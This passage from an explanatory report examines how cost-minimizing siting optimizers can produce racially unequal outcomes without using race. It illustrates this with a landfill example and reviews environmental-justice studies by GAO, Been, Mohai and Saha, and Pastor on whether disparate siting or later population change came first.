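# Past discrimination or neutral cost: explaining the unequal outcomes of optimizing systems

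## How can an optimizer that never sees race recommend unequal outcomes?

An optimizer is a system that chooses the option with the best score on a stated objective, such as lowest total cost, within given limits. Governments and companies use optimizers to pick sites for warehouses and waste plants, route pipelines and delivery vans, and divide budgets. One large family is facility-location models, whose uses, as *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) notes, range from transit stops and emergency services to freight hubs. Such a model can use only distances and costs, with no data on race, and its choices can still place far more of a burden on one racial group than on another. A difference between groups in who receives a burden or benefit, whatever its cause, is called a disparity.

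Different causes can produce the same disparity. An input may stand in for race. A cost may be low today because of discrimination decades ago, or for reasons unrelated to race, such as a long drive from town. Nobody can tell these causes apart from the optimizer's answer alone, and the usual precaution of deleting race from the data does not help.

### Two sites for a landfill

Suppose a city needs a new landfill and has two sites to choose from. A landfill is a locally undesirable land use, a facility that society wants but neighbours do not. The planning scholar Frank Popper introduced the idea in a 1981 article as "locally unwanted land uses", or LULUs, according to Rutgers University's page on him. Popper (1983), in *LP/HC and LULUs*, also gives nuclear power plants, refineries and airports as examples.

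| | Land | Transport | Total | Black share of nearby residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | $4.0m | $7.0m | $11.0m | 70% |
| Site B | $6.0m | $5.5m | $11.5m | 15% |

The optimizer adds up the costs, without using the last column, and picks Site A. Site A's only cost advantage is land, which is $2.0m cheaper than at Site B. Transport is $1.5m cheaper for Site B.

Site A is $0.5m cheaper than B, a little over 4% of the total cost, but the difference in burden is much larger. A landfill goes in one place, so the people around A get all of it and the people around B get none. If 1,000 people live around each site, 700 of the people living beside the landfill are Black, compared with 150 if it were at B. The size of the saving doesn't affect these numbers. If A's land price rose by $499,000, the landfill would still go to A, but if it rose by $501,000, the whole landfill would go to B.

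Repeating the choice spreads facilities more evenly only if the small cost differences do not always favour the same kind of neighbourhood. Suppose the city makes ten such choices over thirty years, and each time the site in the mostly Black neighbourhood is a few per cent cheaper. All ten facilities go to mostly Black neighbourhoods. Letting the optimizer divide the waste between A and B does not necessarily help either. If each site has a fixed cost per tonne, the optimizer would still send every tonne to the cheaper site until that site was full.

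### Where history gets in

People have to give an optimizer an objective, a list of candidate options, constraints that rule options out, and input prices. *Design Insights for Industrial CO2 Capture, Transport, and Storage Systems* (2024) describes a program that routes carbon dioxide from Louisiana's industrial plants to underground storage. Its objective is to minimize the total cost of capture, transport and storage. The researchers gave it 98 candidate storage sites, most of which they found by excluding developed areas, roads, waterways and active oil and gas fields, along with buffer zones around them. They also added estimated land values so that the pipelines would favour cheaper land. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but past discrimination can influence each of the four inputs.

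An optimizer weighs only what its objective includes. In the landfill example, the objective includes the city's spending on land and transport but leaves out the smell, truck traffic and falling house values that affect the neighbours. Adding a dollar value for these harms can backfire, as Ando, Awokuse and colleagues (2023) explain in *Environmental and Natural Resource Economics and Systemic Racism*. Economists usually estimate that value from willingness to pay, the amount people would give up to avoid the harm, which rises with income and probably with wealth. Ando and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which the median Black household in the United States had a net worth of $17,600, against $171,000 for the median White household. The estimated harm is therefore smaller for poorer households, even when they dislike a landfill just as much as richer ones do.

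Suppose the 1,000 people around Site A would each pay $1,000 to avoid the landfill, and the 1,000 people around Site B, who have more money, would each pay $2,000. Counting these amounts as costs brings the total to $12.0m for Site A and $13.5m for Site B, which triples A's advantage from $0.5m to $1.5m. Analysts have to choose how to value the harm, and some choices avoid this effect. Ando and colleagues point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency does not let its value for a statistical life vary with income. Where residents have a claim to clean surroundings, they would ask what payment residents would accept to put up with a loss, which is typically a larger figure.

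The same thing happens outside siting. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition counts against them even when they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

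The candidate list matters because an optimizer can choose only from the options it is given. The standard example is Warren County, North Carolina, where protests in 1982 helped start the American environmental justice movement. Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins (2018) describe the case in *Environmental Justice*. In 1978, dumpers acting for a transformer company illegally spread 31,000 gallons of PCBs, a toxic industrial chemical, along 210 miles of road, and the state needed somewhere to bury the contaminated soil. It wanted a site in the affected region with at least 16 acres around it, away from highly populated areas. The two candidates were a publicly owned landfill in Chatham County, which was 26.9% Black, and a recently foreclosed property in Warren County, which was 59.5% Black. Chatham's residents were invited to take part in the decision because the land there was public, but Warren's were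 not because the land there was private. The soil went to Warren County.

That account doesn't establish that discrimination caused the foreclosure. It does show how much the list of sites can determine the outcome before anyone compares costs. One of the two sites was listed because its owner had lost the property, and the rules about who could object differed between the two. The cost comparison was also poor in hindsight. The Warren site had a shallow water table, evidence of a leak turned up in 1993, and crews later dug up and burned 81,500 tons of soil at a cost of $18 million.

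A constraint works like an infinite price. Suppose the landfill example also has a Site C, which would cost $10.5m and lies in a neighbourhood that is 5% Black and that the zoning code reserves for houses. The optimizer excludes C before comparing costs and again chooses A, the cheapest site left. If officials drew that residential zone decades ago to keep out both Black families and industry, their discrimination now determines where the landfill goes without having changed any price. An analyst would find no sign of it in the cost figures, because C is no longer in the table. The case is plausible, since Ando and colleagues list discriminatory zoning among the things that have kept people of colour out of cleaner neighbourhoods. Users can also set limits that protect disadvantaged areas. When the Louisiana researchers put a heavy penalty on crossing disadvantaged census tracts, which they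 identified by burdens such as pollution and poor health, the length of pipeline in those tracts fell by about 80%.

The effect of history is hardest to see in prices, because the prices are genuine. The seller at Site A really will take $4.0m, but past lending affects what land is worth. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz describe redlining as the refusal of financial firms to serve mostly African American areas. Where banks will not lend, fewer people can buy, so prices fall. An earlier facility can also lower prices, and the cheap land then attracts the next one.

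The optimizer treats the two neighbourhoods identically at this stage, since a dollar at A counts the same as a dollar at B. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) summarizes work by Bohren, Hull and Imas that separates direct discrimination, which happens at the decision under study, from systemic discrimination, which is the total across all stages minus the direct part. In their hiring example, women and men receive equal treatment in the second period, but the process as a whole is still discriminatory because that equal treatment does not undo what happened in the first. An optimizer that adds up market prices can likewise have no direct discrimination while the total across all stages remains unknown.

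### Three explanations for the same answer

People who accuse an algorithm of discriminating usually have proxy use in mind. A proxy variable is an input other than group membership that carries information about it, such as a postcode. Proxy use means that the input affects the decision because it reveals group membership, not because it measures a real cost. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts et al., 2024) borrows the computer scientist Michael Tschantz's distinction between proxy use and proxy capacity, which means only that the input could reveal the group. Proxy capacity is very common. In a city where land is cheaper in Black neighbourhoods, for example, a low land price is evidence of who lives nearby, whether or not a decision exploits it.

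Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give the example of a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which predict certain cancers. Black customers pay more as a result, but membership is probably a proxy for genetic risk rather than race, because members are more likely to have the variants in their families. Membership would stop predicting claims if the model included each customer's genetic risk, but it would predict them as well as before if the model included race instead. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetics, and the racial disparity is a side effect.

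Under the same test, the land figure for Site A involves no proxy use if the $4.0m is a price in a signed contract. The city has to pay that price, so it belongs in the sum, and it would still belong there if everyone near A were White. Proxy use can enter a cost calculation only if some number in it is an estimate or someone picked the inputs with race in mind.

Race could still influence the optimizer through a cost estimate. Suppose the $7.0m for transport at A includes a forecast of delays from local opposition, made by a model trained on old permit disputes. The model predicts short delays for A's postcode because officials in those years overrode Black residents' objections. Officials no longer do this, so the predicted saving isn't real. The postcode affects the forecast by revealing residents' race. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination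 Law*, call the deliberate version masking, in which a company that wants to turn away applicants of one ethnicity finds a postcode that correlates with it and rejects applicants from there.

An inherited cost is a real cost that would have been different without past discrimination. If Site A's land would have sold for $5.0m had the city's banks lent to everyone, then $1.0m of the optimizer's saving is inherited. The city does save that money, and this can happen even if nobody at the planning office did anything wrong.

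A neutral cost is a real cost that would have been the same without past discrimination. Site A may flood, for example, or it may be remote, which would explain both its cheap land and its expensive transport. Remote land is cheap whatever the racial make-up of the area.

A single price can reflect both neutral costs and past discrimination, and most prices probably do. Site A's land may be $2.0m cheaper than Site B's because of distance, with redlining widening or narrowing that gap by a smaller amount. A separate calculation is needed to find how large the part due to discrimination must be for removing it to change the optimizer's choice. Both kinds of cost look the same on an invoice, because telling them apart requires knowing what the price would have been without the discrimination.

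What counts as a proxy is also disputed. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its link to the group. Prince and Schwarcz require only that its usefulness come from that link "at least in part". An opposition forecast that was half accurate would therefore be a proxy under the second definition but not the first. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, suspects that research which tries to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such may be misusing the concept.

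### Why deleting race does not separate them

Computer scientists call leaving race out "fairness through unawareness", and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the usual objection, that inputs such as location carry the same information. That objection is sound, but there is a more basic one for a cost-minimizing optimizer. The landfill calculation never included race, so removing the last column of the table leaves the totals at $11.0m and $11.5m. The totals are the same whether the delay forecast is a proxy for race, redlining depressed the land price, or Site A is merely remote, so checking whether they change without race cannot favour any of these explanations.

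In systems that learn from data, deletion also fails when the remaining inputs reveal a person's group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a classifier to guess each record's group from those inputs. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. For ethnicity, the classifier scored 0.98 on a dataset about violent crime rates, but only 0.69 on one about reoffending and 0.68 on one about employment. Deleting race therefore removes almost no information about it from the crime data but hides a good deal in the other two datasets, so the claim that race can always be reconstructed is overstated.

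In their next experiment, they introduced the discrimination themselves. They flipped favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group's training records, then trained models that had no access to group membership. With every favourable outcome flipped, the gap between the groups in how often a deserving case got a favourable prediction rose from 0.33 to 0.67 in the crime data, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 in the employment data. The models reproduced past discrimination most strongly where the other inputs revealed group membership, and removing the most revealing inputs one at a time weakened the effect.

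Removing the proxies as well is difficult. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds that courts and programmers have no settled definition of a proxy and argues that the choice is ultimately political. Prince and Schwarcz add that a learning system denied the obvious proxies will find less obvious ones. If the city did manage to delete every input that correlates with race, the land price would be deleted too. The optimizer would then compare transport alone and pick B, and the city would pay $0.5m more than it would have at A. Some residents may think moving the burden is reason enough, but nobody would know why A's land was cheap. Ceccon and colleagues knew which records in their experiment were false because they had falsified them, whereas a land price comes with no record of whether discrimination lowered it.

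Better measurement of proxies has the same limitation. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test that looks for any range of an input's values in which one group is unusually concentrated, and measures the concentration by how much it shifts the odds of belonging to that group. Suppose the invented city is 25% Black, while 70% of the people living beside its cheapest land are Black. The odds that a resident is Black rise from 25:75 to 70:30, a factor of seven. Sharma leaves it to each organisation to decide what factor is too high, noting that lenders accept credit scores even though these clearly differ between groups. The test is sensible for a lender screening hundreds of inputs, but it measures an input's capacity to act as a proxy, so the factor is seven whether the land is cheap because of redlining or because of floods.

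### Why facility siting is a good place to learn from

Researchers have studied this problem in the siting of polluting facilities since the early 1980s. In their typical case, as in the landfill example, a decision-maker compares places, gives price a lot of weight, and puts the whole burden on one place, where residents are disproportionately poor or Black. A correlation between race and pollution was easy to find but harder to explain. The 2019 version of Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins's review lists four possible mechanisms, including firms choosing minority neighbourhoods, households moving towards the nuisance, and discriminatory politics or enforcement. Vicki Been, a law professor at New York University, had described the difficulty in a 1994 article in the magazine *Resources*. Been accepted that siting decisions had fallen disproportionately on Black communities, but refused to infer discrimination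 from that alone, because land prices, transport networks and closeness to the source of the waste could have the same effect incidentally. Been also noticed that the best-known studies had described neighbourhoods as they were after the facilities opened, so it was unclear whether the residents or the facility had come first.

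## Which came first, the residents or the facility?

To apply Been's point about dates, researchers can use the census nearest to the year each site was chosen to compare the people living around it with people elsewhere. If poor or minority residents already made up an unusually large share of the people there, researchers call it disparate siting. They can then follow the same areas through later censuses. If those areas become poorer or more heavily minority after the facility opens, and other places do not, that is post-siting demographic change. Both can happen at the same site.

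The order matters because the remedies differ. Been starts from the fact that 17% to 20% of American households move each year (*Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods*, Yale Law Journal, 1994). A new landfill gives those who can afford to leave a reason to go. It may also lower house prices, which brings in people with less money. Discrimination by sellers and landlords then pushes Black families of any income towards the places that others are leaving. If these market dynamics, as Been called them, are strong, a city could spread its landfills evenly and still find them surrounded by poor and minority residents a generation later.

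### What one census leaves out

Three early studies made the subject famous, and none of them separates the two processes. In December 1982 two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to look at the hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states that were not attached to a factory. There were four. *Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983) reports that the census areas around them were 90%, 66%, 52% and 38% Black in 1980. The three states containing the landfills were between 22% and 30% Black. About 3,000 people lived in the four areas. GAO said it had not determined why the sites were chosen or who lived there at the time.

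In the same year the sociologist Robert Bullard published a study of Houston, which was then 28% Black. He reported that 21 of the city's 25 landfills and incinerators stood in predominantly Black neighbourhoods. The figures came from work for a lawsuit over a Houston landfill. Bullard later told Been by letter that the figures were based on the census nearest to each facility's opening, but the published article cites only the 1980 census. Been could not determine which censuses were used because the court clerk had destroyed the exhibits.

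The United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice made this a national question in 1987. It compared zip code areas with any of 415 commercial hazardous waste facilities to areas with none. The minority share of the population was about twice as high in areas with one facility that was not a landfill as in areas with none, and more than three times as high in areas with several facilities or one of the five largest landfills. The commission acknowledged that this correlation did not show cause and effect.

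Suppose three towns each got a landfill in 1975 and are each 60% Black today. In 1975, the first was 60% Black, the second 20% and the third 90%. A study of today's census would treat them as identical, even though only the first and third were heavily Black when they got their landfills, and only the second changed in the direction that market dynamics predicts, since its Black share rose.

The usual measure of disproportion has another weakness, which better dates would not fix. It compares percentages and ignores how many people are exposed. Been imagines a choice between a town of 5,000 people, 12% of them minority, and a town of 1,000 people, 20% of them minority. If the national share is 12%, a landfill in the smaller town counts as disproportionate, but it exposes 200 minority residents instead of 600. The commission's own report shows how much the choice of measure can matter. When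 it counted people for uncontrolled toxic waste sites, it found that 57% of Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with such a site, against 54% of white Americans.

### Going back to the siting dates

Been reran the GAO and Houston studies with census figures from around the time officials chose each site. Three of GAO's landfills had opened in 1972 or 1977, so officials had probably chosen the sites in the early or mid-1970s, and Been used the 1970 census for them. For the Warren County landfill, which GAO dated to 1979, Been used the 1980 census. The areas GAO studied did not match published census units, so Been used the closest county subdivision for each landfill.

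| Host area | Black share at siting census | Share in the state | Ratio | Black share in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gainesville, Alabama | 84.3% | 26.2% | 3.2 | 81.9% |
| Landsford, South Carolina | 50.3% | 30.5% | 1.6 | 32.3% |
| Sumter Southwest, South Carolina | 68.5% | 30.5% | 2.2 | 46.4% |
| Shocco, North Carolina | 74.0% | 22.4% | 3.3 | 73.9% |

Figures from the time of siting strengthened the case for disparate siting. GAO had found a Black majority around three of the four landfills, while Been found a Black majority around all four when they were sited. The figures did not support the market dynamics explanation, because the Black share of the population fell afterward in all four areas, by about a third in the two in South Carolina.

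Been suggested that the landfills brought jobs, and that white workers who came for those jobs may have displaced Black residents. The head counts in Been's own table fit this poorly. Between 1970 and 1990, the number of Black residents around the two South Carolina landfills rose from 1,135 to 1,219 in Landsford and from 719 to 1,013 in Sumter Southwest. Their share of the population fell because the number of other residents grew faster. A study of percentages would therefore record an improvement even though more Black people lived near the landfills.

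The results for Houston were different. Been removed old municipal sites that had closed by the 1970s and several duplicate landfill entries from Bullard's list, leaving seven landfills and three small incinerators. At the census that Been judged most relevant, three of the landfills and two of the incinerators were in areas with a larger Black share than the city as a whole. Since Houston was about a quarter Black, Been took five out of ten as a sign of some disproportion. That inference is loose because the right comparison is with the share of Houston's neighbourhoods that were above the city average, which Been does not report.

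One of the five also depends on which census is used. The Whispering Pines landfill opened in 1978, and the Black share of the surrounding population rose from 25.1% in 1970 to 67.6% in 1980. Been used the 1980 figure, reasoning that the siting decision probably came after 1975. But for the GAO landfills that opened in 1977, Been had preferred the 1970 figures because officials would have had only the 1970 census. By that reasoning, the Black share around Whispering Pines was just below the city's 25.7%, and the count is four out of ten. If the share rose steadily, it was about 46% by 1975, so I wouldn't rely on either count.

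After the landfills were sited, the Black share of the population rose between 1970 and 1980 around all seven. Around the Holmes Road landfill, which opened in 1970, it rose from 26% to 80%, and house values fell from 114% of the county median in 1970 to 65% in 1990. By 1990 every landfill area had a higher Black share than the city. Two of the seven areas were clearly poorer than the county when their landfills opened, and five were by 1990.

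This is the best evidence for market dynamics in the early literature, but Been had no figures for the years before most of the landfills opened, so we can't tell whether the area around Holmes Road was already changing. Changes after a landfill opens may also have other causes. The two Ruffino landfills opened in 1953 and 1956, and the Black share of the population around them was 7.3% in 1960, 4.1% in 1970 and 7.6% in 1980. It rose to 33.0% by 1990, but that increase began about 25 years after the landfills opened, so it is hard to attribute to them.

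### Why counting only the host tract hides a disparity

Four rural landfills and ten urban sites were too few to settle the question, so Been obtained a grant from the Environmental Protection Agency for a larger study, published as Been and Gupta (1997), *Coming to the Nuisance or Going to the Barrios*. According to a later literature review by Paul Mohai of the University of Michigan and Robin Saha of the University of Montana, *Which came first, people or pollution?* (2015), Been and Gupta found no significant evidence that a larger Black population made a neighbourhood more likely to get a hazardous waste facility. They found some evidence for Hispanic neighbourhoods in 1970, but not in 1980 or 1990. Poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to be chosen, and the chosen neighbourhoods did not change much afterwards. Oakes, Anderton and Anderson had reached similar conclusions in 1996, after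 comparing host areas with other areas that had similarly high industrial employment.

These national studies therefore supported neither explanation, even though something must have produced the disparities that other researchers kept finding. Mohai and Saha attribute this to the unit of measurement. Both studies compared census tracts that contain a facility with tracts that do not. The Census Bureau draws tracts to hold roughly 2,500 to 8,000 people, so they are small in cities and large in the countryside. Among tracts with a hazardous waste facility, the smallest covers 0.07 square miles and the largest 7,521. Mohai and Saha had also found that 71% of the facilities lie within half a mile of their tract's boundary, and 49% within a quarter of a mile. Many of the nearest neighbours therefore live in the next tract, and the tract method puts them in the comparison group.

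Suppose a city has ten tracts with equal populations, and a landfill stands on the edge of a tract that is 30% Black. The tract across the road is 70% Black, and the other eight are 25% Black. The tract method compares 30% in the host tract with an average of 30% in the other nine, so it shows no disparity. But if a circle around the landfill takes in half of the host tract and half of the tract across the road, the population inside is 50% Black, against 28% outside.

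Mohai and Saha call the second approach distance-based. In one version, each tract that the circle touches contributes residents in proportion to the area inside, so a tract of 4,000 people with a quarter of its area in the circle counts as 1,000 people. This assumes that people live evenly across the tract, which is often false, particularly next to a landfill, but it is still better than treating people across the road from a site as unaffected. Been recognized this problem in 1994 and merged the two tracts whenever a Houston site lay on their border.

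Counting the residents within a set distance of a facility does not always show a disparity. GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995) reports that, in a national sample of municipal landfills, which take ordinary rubbish, fewer than half had a higher share of minority or low-income residents within a mile than in the rest of their county. Findings about hazardous waste may not hold for other facilities, or when the comparison is with the county instead of the country.

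### Los Angeles, before and after

In *Which came first?*, Pastor, Sadd and Hipp (2001) applied the distance-based approach to hazardous waste facilities in Los Angeles County. They obtained each facility's arrival date and drew quarter-mile and one-mile circles around it. They also used a database that adjusted the 1970 and 1980 census figures to fit the 1990 tract boundaries, because otherwise a boundary change could look like a population change.

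*Building Social Capital to Protect Natural Capital* (Pastor, 2001) reports averages for Los Angeles County. In 1970 the population within a mile of the places that would receive a facility over the next twenty years was 50.5% minority, against 31.8% for the county. Household income there was $8,742 a year, against $10,032. Between 1970 and 1990 the minority share rose by 23.7 percentage points within a mile of the facilities and by 24.6 points in the county as a whole, so the rise near the facilities is not strong support for market dynamics.

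The minority share in 1970 still predicted which places would get a facility after the researchers controlled for income, population density and home ownership. Facilities also tended to arrive where the minority share was already rising. In some places that got a facility, the total minority share was steady but one minority group was replacing another, which the researchers called ethnic churning. Pastor's explanation is that neighbours who have only just met find it harder to organize against a facility.

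The effect was large enough to matter in practice. According to *New Study Documents How Hazards Are Sited*, UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the research, a rule that no new facility could worsen existing inequality by race or income would have stopped or changed nearly half of the county's sitings between 1970 and 1990. Morello-Frosch, Pastor, Porras and colleagues (2002) say in *Environmental justice and regional inequality in southern California* that it is unclear whether any of this holds outside southern California.

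### The national study of 319 facilities

Mohai and Saha (2015) then did a national study using circles, in a companion paper to their review. They began with 413 commercial hazardous waste facilities that were operating in 1999 and confirmed opening dates with owners and regulators. Dates before 1966 proved unreliable, which left 319 facilities that opened from 1966 to 1995. They split these into six five-year cohorts, drew a circle of 3 km radius around each facility, and compared the population inside with everyone living more than 3 km from a facility. They used the 1970 census for the two earliest cohorts, 1980 for the middle two and 1990 for the last two.

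Around the time of siting, the circles in every cohort had a smaller white share of residents than the rest of the country. When Mohai and Saha repeated the comparison with host tracts alone, most of the differences disappeared and some reversed. This is good evidence that the earlier national studies found so little because of their method.

The disparities also widened after the facilities opened, but this is weaker evidence for market dynamics than it would normally be, because the white share had already been falling, and the Hispanic share rising, for a decade or two before some of the facilities arrived. Both trends continued afterwards. In absolute numbers, too, white residents were leaving and Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander residents were arriving both before and after the siting. The number of Black residents hardly changed around most cohorts of facilities. Mohai and Saha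 conclude that neighbourhoods already undergoing demographic change attracted facilities, and that there is little sign that the facilities caused the change.

The study's design has some weak points. Its earliest census is from 1970, so it could not detect earlier trends around the 81 facilities that opened by 1975. Of the 319 facilities, 172 opened in the five years up to the census that describes their surroundings, so some residents who arrived after a facility opened are counted as having been there before it. The list also leaves out facilities that closed before 1999, which would exaggerate the disparity at siting if facilities in richer or whiter areas were more likely to close. Finally, some of the population change comes from births and deaths rather than migration. In 2000, births and deaths were adding about 15 more people per 1,000 a year to the Hispanic population than to the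 non-Hispanic white population, a difference of about 16% over a decade.

### What the regressions show

Mohai and Saha then asked whether race predicted siting after accounting for property values and class. They counted a tract as getting a facility if at least half of its area lay within 3 km of a new one, and used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of this changed with each input. One version included only racial and ethnic shares. The other added average property value, the share of college graduates, and the shares of residents in professional or managerial jobs and in production, transport or labouring jobs. In the table below, a positive number means that a larger share went with higher odds of getting a facility, and "ns" means that the number is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

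| Opened | Facilities | Black share, race only | Black share, with controls | Hispanic share, with controls | Asian and Pacific Islander share, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 26 | 0.775 | −1.380 | 1.098 | not included |
| 1971–75 | 55 | 1.121 | −0.525 | 0.260 (ns) | not included |
| 1976–80 | 88 | 1.029 | 0.785 | 1.846 | 3.017 |
| 1981–85 | 68 | 2.240 | 1.901 | 2.004 | 1.867 (ns) |
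| 1986–90 | 58 | 0.636 | 0.292 (ns) | 1.667 | 3.554 |
| 1991–95 | 24 | 0.292 (ns) | −0.261 (ns) | −3.295 (ns) | 3.721 |

For 1981–85, the figure of 1.901 means that, with the other inputs equal, a share of Black residents ten percentage points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of getting a facility. For 1966–70, the same difference was associated with about 13% lower odds.

Mohai and Saha write that race remained a significant predictor "throughout all the siting periods" despite the controls. Their table does not support this. For 1971–75 no racial share predicts siting in the direction they expected, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. With controls, the Black share is a positive and significant predictor only from 1976 to 1985, which covers 156 of the 319 facilities, and it is significantly negative in the two earliest cohorts. For 1991–95 only the Asian and Pacific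 Islander share predicts siting, and that result rests on 24 facilities. The Hispanic share is the most consistent predictor, positive and significant in four of the six cohorts. In their conclusion they write "nearly all", which is closer but still obscures how much the result depends on the group and the decade.

Property values predicted siting only from 1981 onwards. Mohai and Saha take this as evidence against the idea that companies were simply looking for cheap land. But a tract's average property value is a rough stand-in for the price of an industrial plot. Past discrimination can also lower property values, so controlling for them may remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

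The regression's estimates are probably also less precise than they appear. One siting decision creates a host tract wherever a tract lies mostly inside the circle, so 26 facilities produce many more than 26 host tracts, and neighbouring tracts tend to resemble each other. Without a correction for this, the regression counts one decision as several independent ones.

The larger difficulty is the comparison group. Hazardous waste facilities need to be near the factories that produce the waste, but the controls include neither distance to industry nor industrial land. Some of the racial disparity may therefore come from comparing industrial parts of cities with farmland and suburbs. Oakes and colleagues avoided this by using only tracts with industrial jobs, though they identified hosts by tract rather than by distance from a facility. The strongest national design would combine their comparison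 group with Mohai and Saha's circles around facilities.

### The path of least resistance

Cheap land may not fully explain why facilities were placed in these neighbourhoods. Mohai and Saha favour the "path of least resistance" explanation, in which companies expect local opposition to bring bad publicity and delay, so they choose places where they think residents lack the money and political influence to stop them. Those residents are disproportionately poor and minority, so the pattern can arise even if no one involved dislikes them.

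Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In an earlier study of Michigan, Saha and Mohai found little disparity in siting before 1970, but a clear disparity appeared in the 1970s, grew in the 1980s and continued after 1990. The increase coincided with public alarm over toxic waste, especially after the disaster at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Once richer white communities began to fight new facilities, companies had more reason to look elsewhere. In Los Angeles, Morello-Frosch and colleagues report that tracts with or near a facility had a lower proportion of registered voters.

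The national regressions provide weaker support for the political explanation than Mohai and Saha suggest. They contain no measure of political influence, so the occupation figures stand in for it. Tracts with more professionals and managers were less likely to get a facility in four cohorts, which fits that explanation. But in three cohorts, tracts with more production workers were more likely to get a facility, and in the last two they were less likely. Production workers also tend to live near factories, where a waste company would want to build regardless of the residents' political influence.

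An optimizer can favor places with the least local opposition without anyone intending it, as it would in the landfill example by using a forecast of the delays that opposition would cause.

### Applying the timing test to an optimizer

Someone checking an optimizer's choice should start by finding the date of every input. Suppose the city picks Site A in 2026, using a land price from 2025 and a population count from 2020. If a waste depot opened next door in 1995, when the area was 30% Black, then both the low price and the 70% Black share in the 2020 count may partly result from that earlier decision. Companies also make decisions about a facility after it opens. The economist James Hamilton studied hazardous waste companies' plans in 1987 to expand or shrink existing sites. According to Been's summary, race did not predict which sites would expand, but companies were less likely to plan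 cuts where the county's minority share was higher.

The analyst should also choose the comparison area before looking at the result. North Carolina's search for a place to bury its contaminated soil offers several choices. According to GAO, the state considered more than 90 locations. Eleven looked likely to meet the criteria, and ground tests ruled out nine of those, leaving sites in Chatham and Warren Counties. The analyst could compare Warren with Chatham, the eleven likely locations, all the locations considered or the whole state, depending on the question.

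In the landfill example, suppose the city is 25% Black but the neighbourhoods around all its industrially zoned plots average 60% Black. Site A's 70% is nearly three times the city's share but only slightly above the average for the available plots. Most of the disparity was therefore already present in the list of candidate sites before the optimizer compared any costs. An analyst who chooses between these comparisons after seeing the result can make the optimizer appear responsible for a large disparity or a small one.

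Trends before the decision need the same attention. If the Black share of the population around Site A rose from 40% to 55% to 70% over two decades, a rise to 85% in the decade after the landfill opens just continues the trend. The landfill's effect is any change beyond that, ideally measured against neighbourhoods that had the same trend but no landfill.

Establishing which came first should be easier with an optimizer than it was for Mohai and Saha, who had to contact owners and regulators to learn when facilities had opened. The city can save the full list of candidates, the prices and their dates on the day it chooses a site. It would then have a record of the rejected sites, which siting researchers almost never had.

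Even a complete record will not show why Site A's land was $2.0m cheaper when the city chose it. Suppose the area was already 70% Black and had been for decades, so the residents came before the facility. Redlining could have produced both the low price and the racial make-up before the earliest census anyone checks, but the land could equally be cheap because it floods.

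## If residents moved in after the facility, is the market a neutral explanation?

If the people around a landfill moved in after it opened, whoever chose the site did not choose it because of them. Whether the disparity has a neutral cause still depends on why those people moved there and whether they could have gone anywhere else. The facility may also have changed the price of the land around it, and that price is a factor in the next siting decision.

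### How people and pollution end up together

Banzhaf and colleagues sort the possible causes into firms' siting choices, households' moves, bargaining between firms and households, and politics.

Firms may want to keep pollution away from white people, but more often they want cheap land, low wages or good transport, and find them where poorer people live. The review calls the first explanation a "red herring", since few activists have it in mind. Past discrimination can also affect where firms find what they want. For example, a plant may need to be near an expressway whose route may result from an earlier discriminatory decision. Government agencies can also steer firms through permits and incentives.

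Economists say that households that move near existing pollution are "coming to the nuisance". Suppose a flat beside a landfill costs $300 a month less than the same flat across town. That saving is 12% of income for a household earning $30,000 a year and 3% for one earning $120,000. The poorer household may take the flat even if it dislikes the smell as much as the richer one does. If one racial group is poorer than another at every percentile of income, its members will on average live with more pollution, even if nobody discriminates against them when they move.

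The best case for calling the market neutral is that poor families are the best judges of how to use what little money they have. Banzhaf and colleagues accept that the result may therefore be "efficient", given each household's means. On this view the injustice lies in the distribution of income. But past discrimination may have shaped incomes as well, so the same question arises about them.

Bargaining would compensate the neighbours. If residents could refuse a landfill and knew what it would do to them, they would accept it only for a payment, jobs or a park that left them better off. Firms would still look for places where they could pay less because few people lived there or residents badly needed the money.

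In practice residents often lack that power. In 1988 a company proposed a toxic waste incinerator near Kettleman City, California, where 90% of residents were Hispanic and 40% spoke no English. Residents got poor public notice, grudging translation and meetings in hard-to-reach places. Kings County initially approved the plan. It would have received $7 million a year to spread over 1,400 square miles, while the pollution would have stayed in Kettleman City. Even people who sign contracts can get worse terms. Banzhaf and colleagues cite a study of gas leases in Tarrant County, Texas, in which Black homeowners were less likely than white homeowners with similar incomes to have clauses limiting health and environmental risks.

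The evidence on politics and enforcement is mixed. A 1992 study of environmental lawsuits found that penalties for polluters were lower and clean-ups slower in areas with more minority residents. Later research on inspections and penalties found no separate effect of race, and a study of clean-up standards found stricter cancer-risk targets where the minority share was higher. Residents' ability to organize had a more consistent effect.

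### Why population totals do not show who moved

Been's market dynamics explanation is a version of coming to the nuisance. Testing it requires knowing who moved and from where, but a census gives only the number of people in each place.

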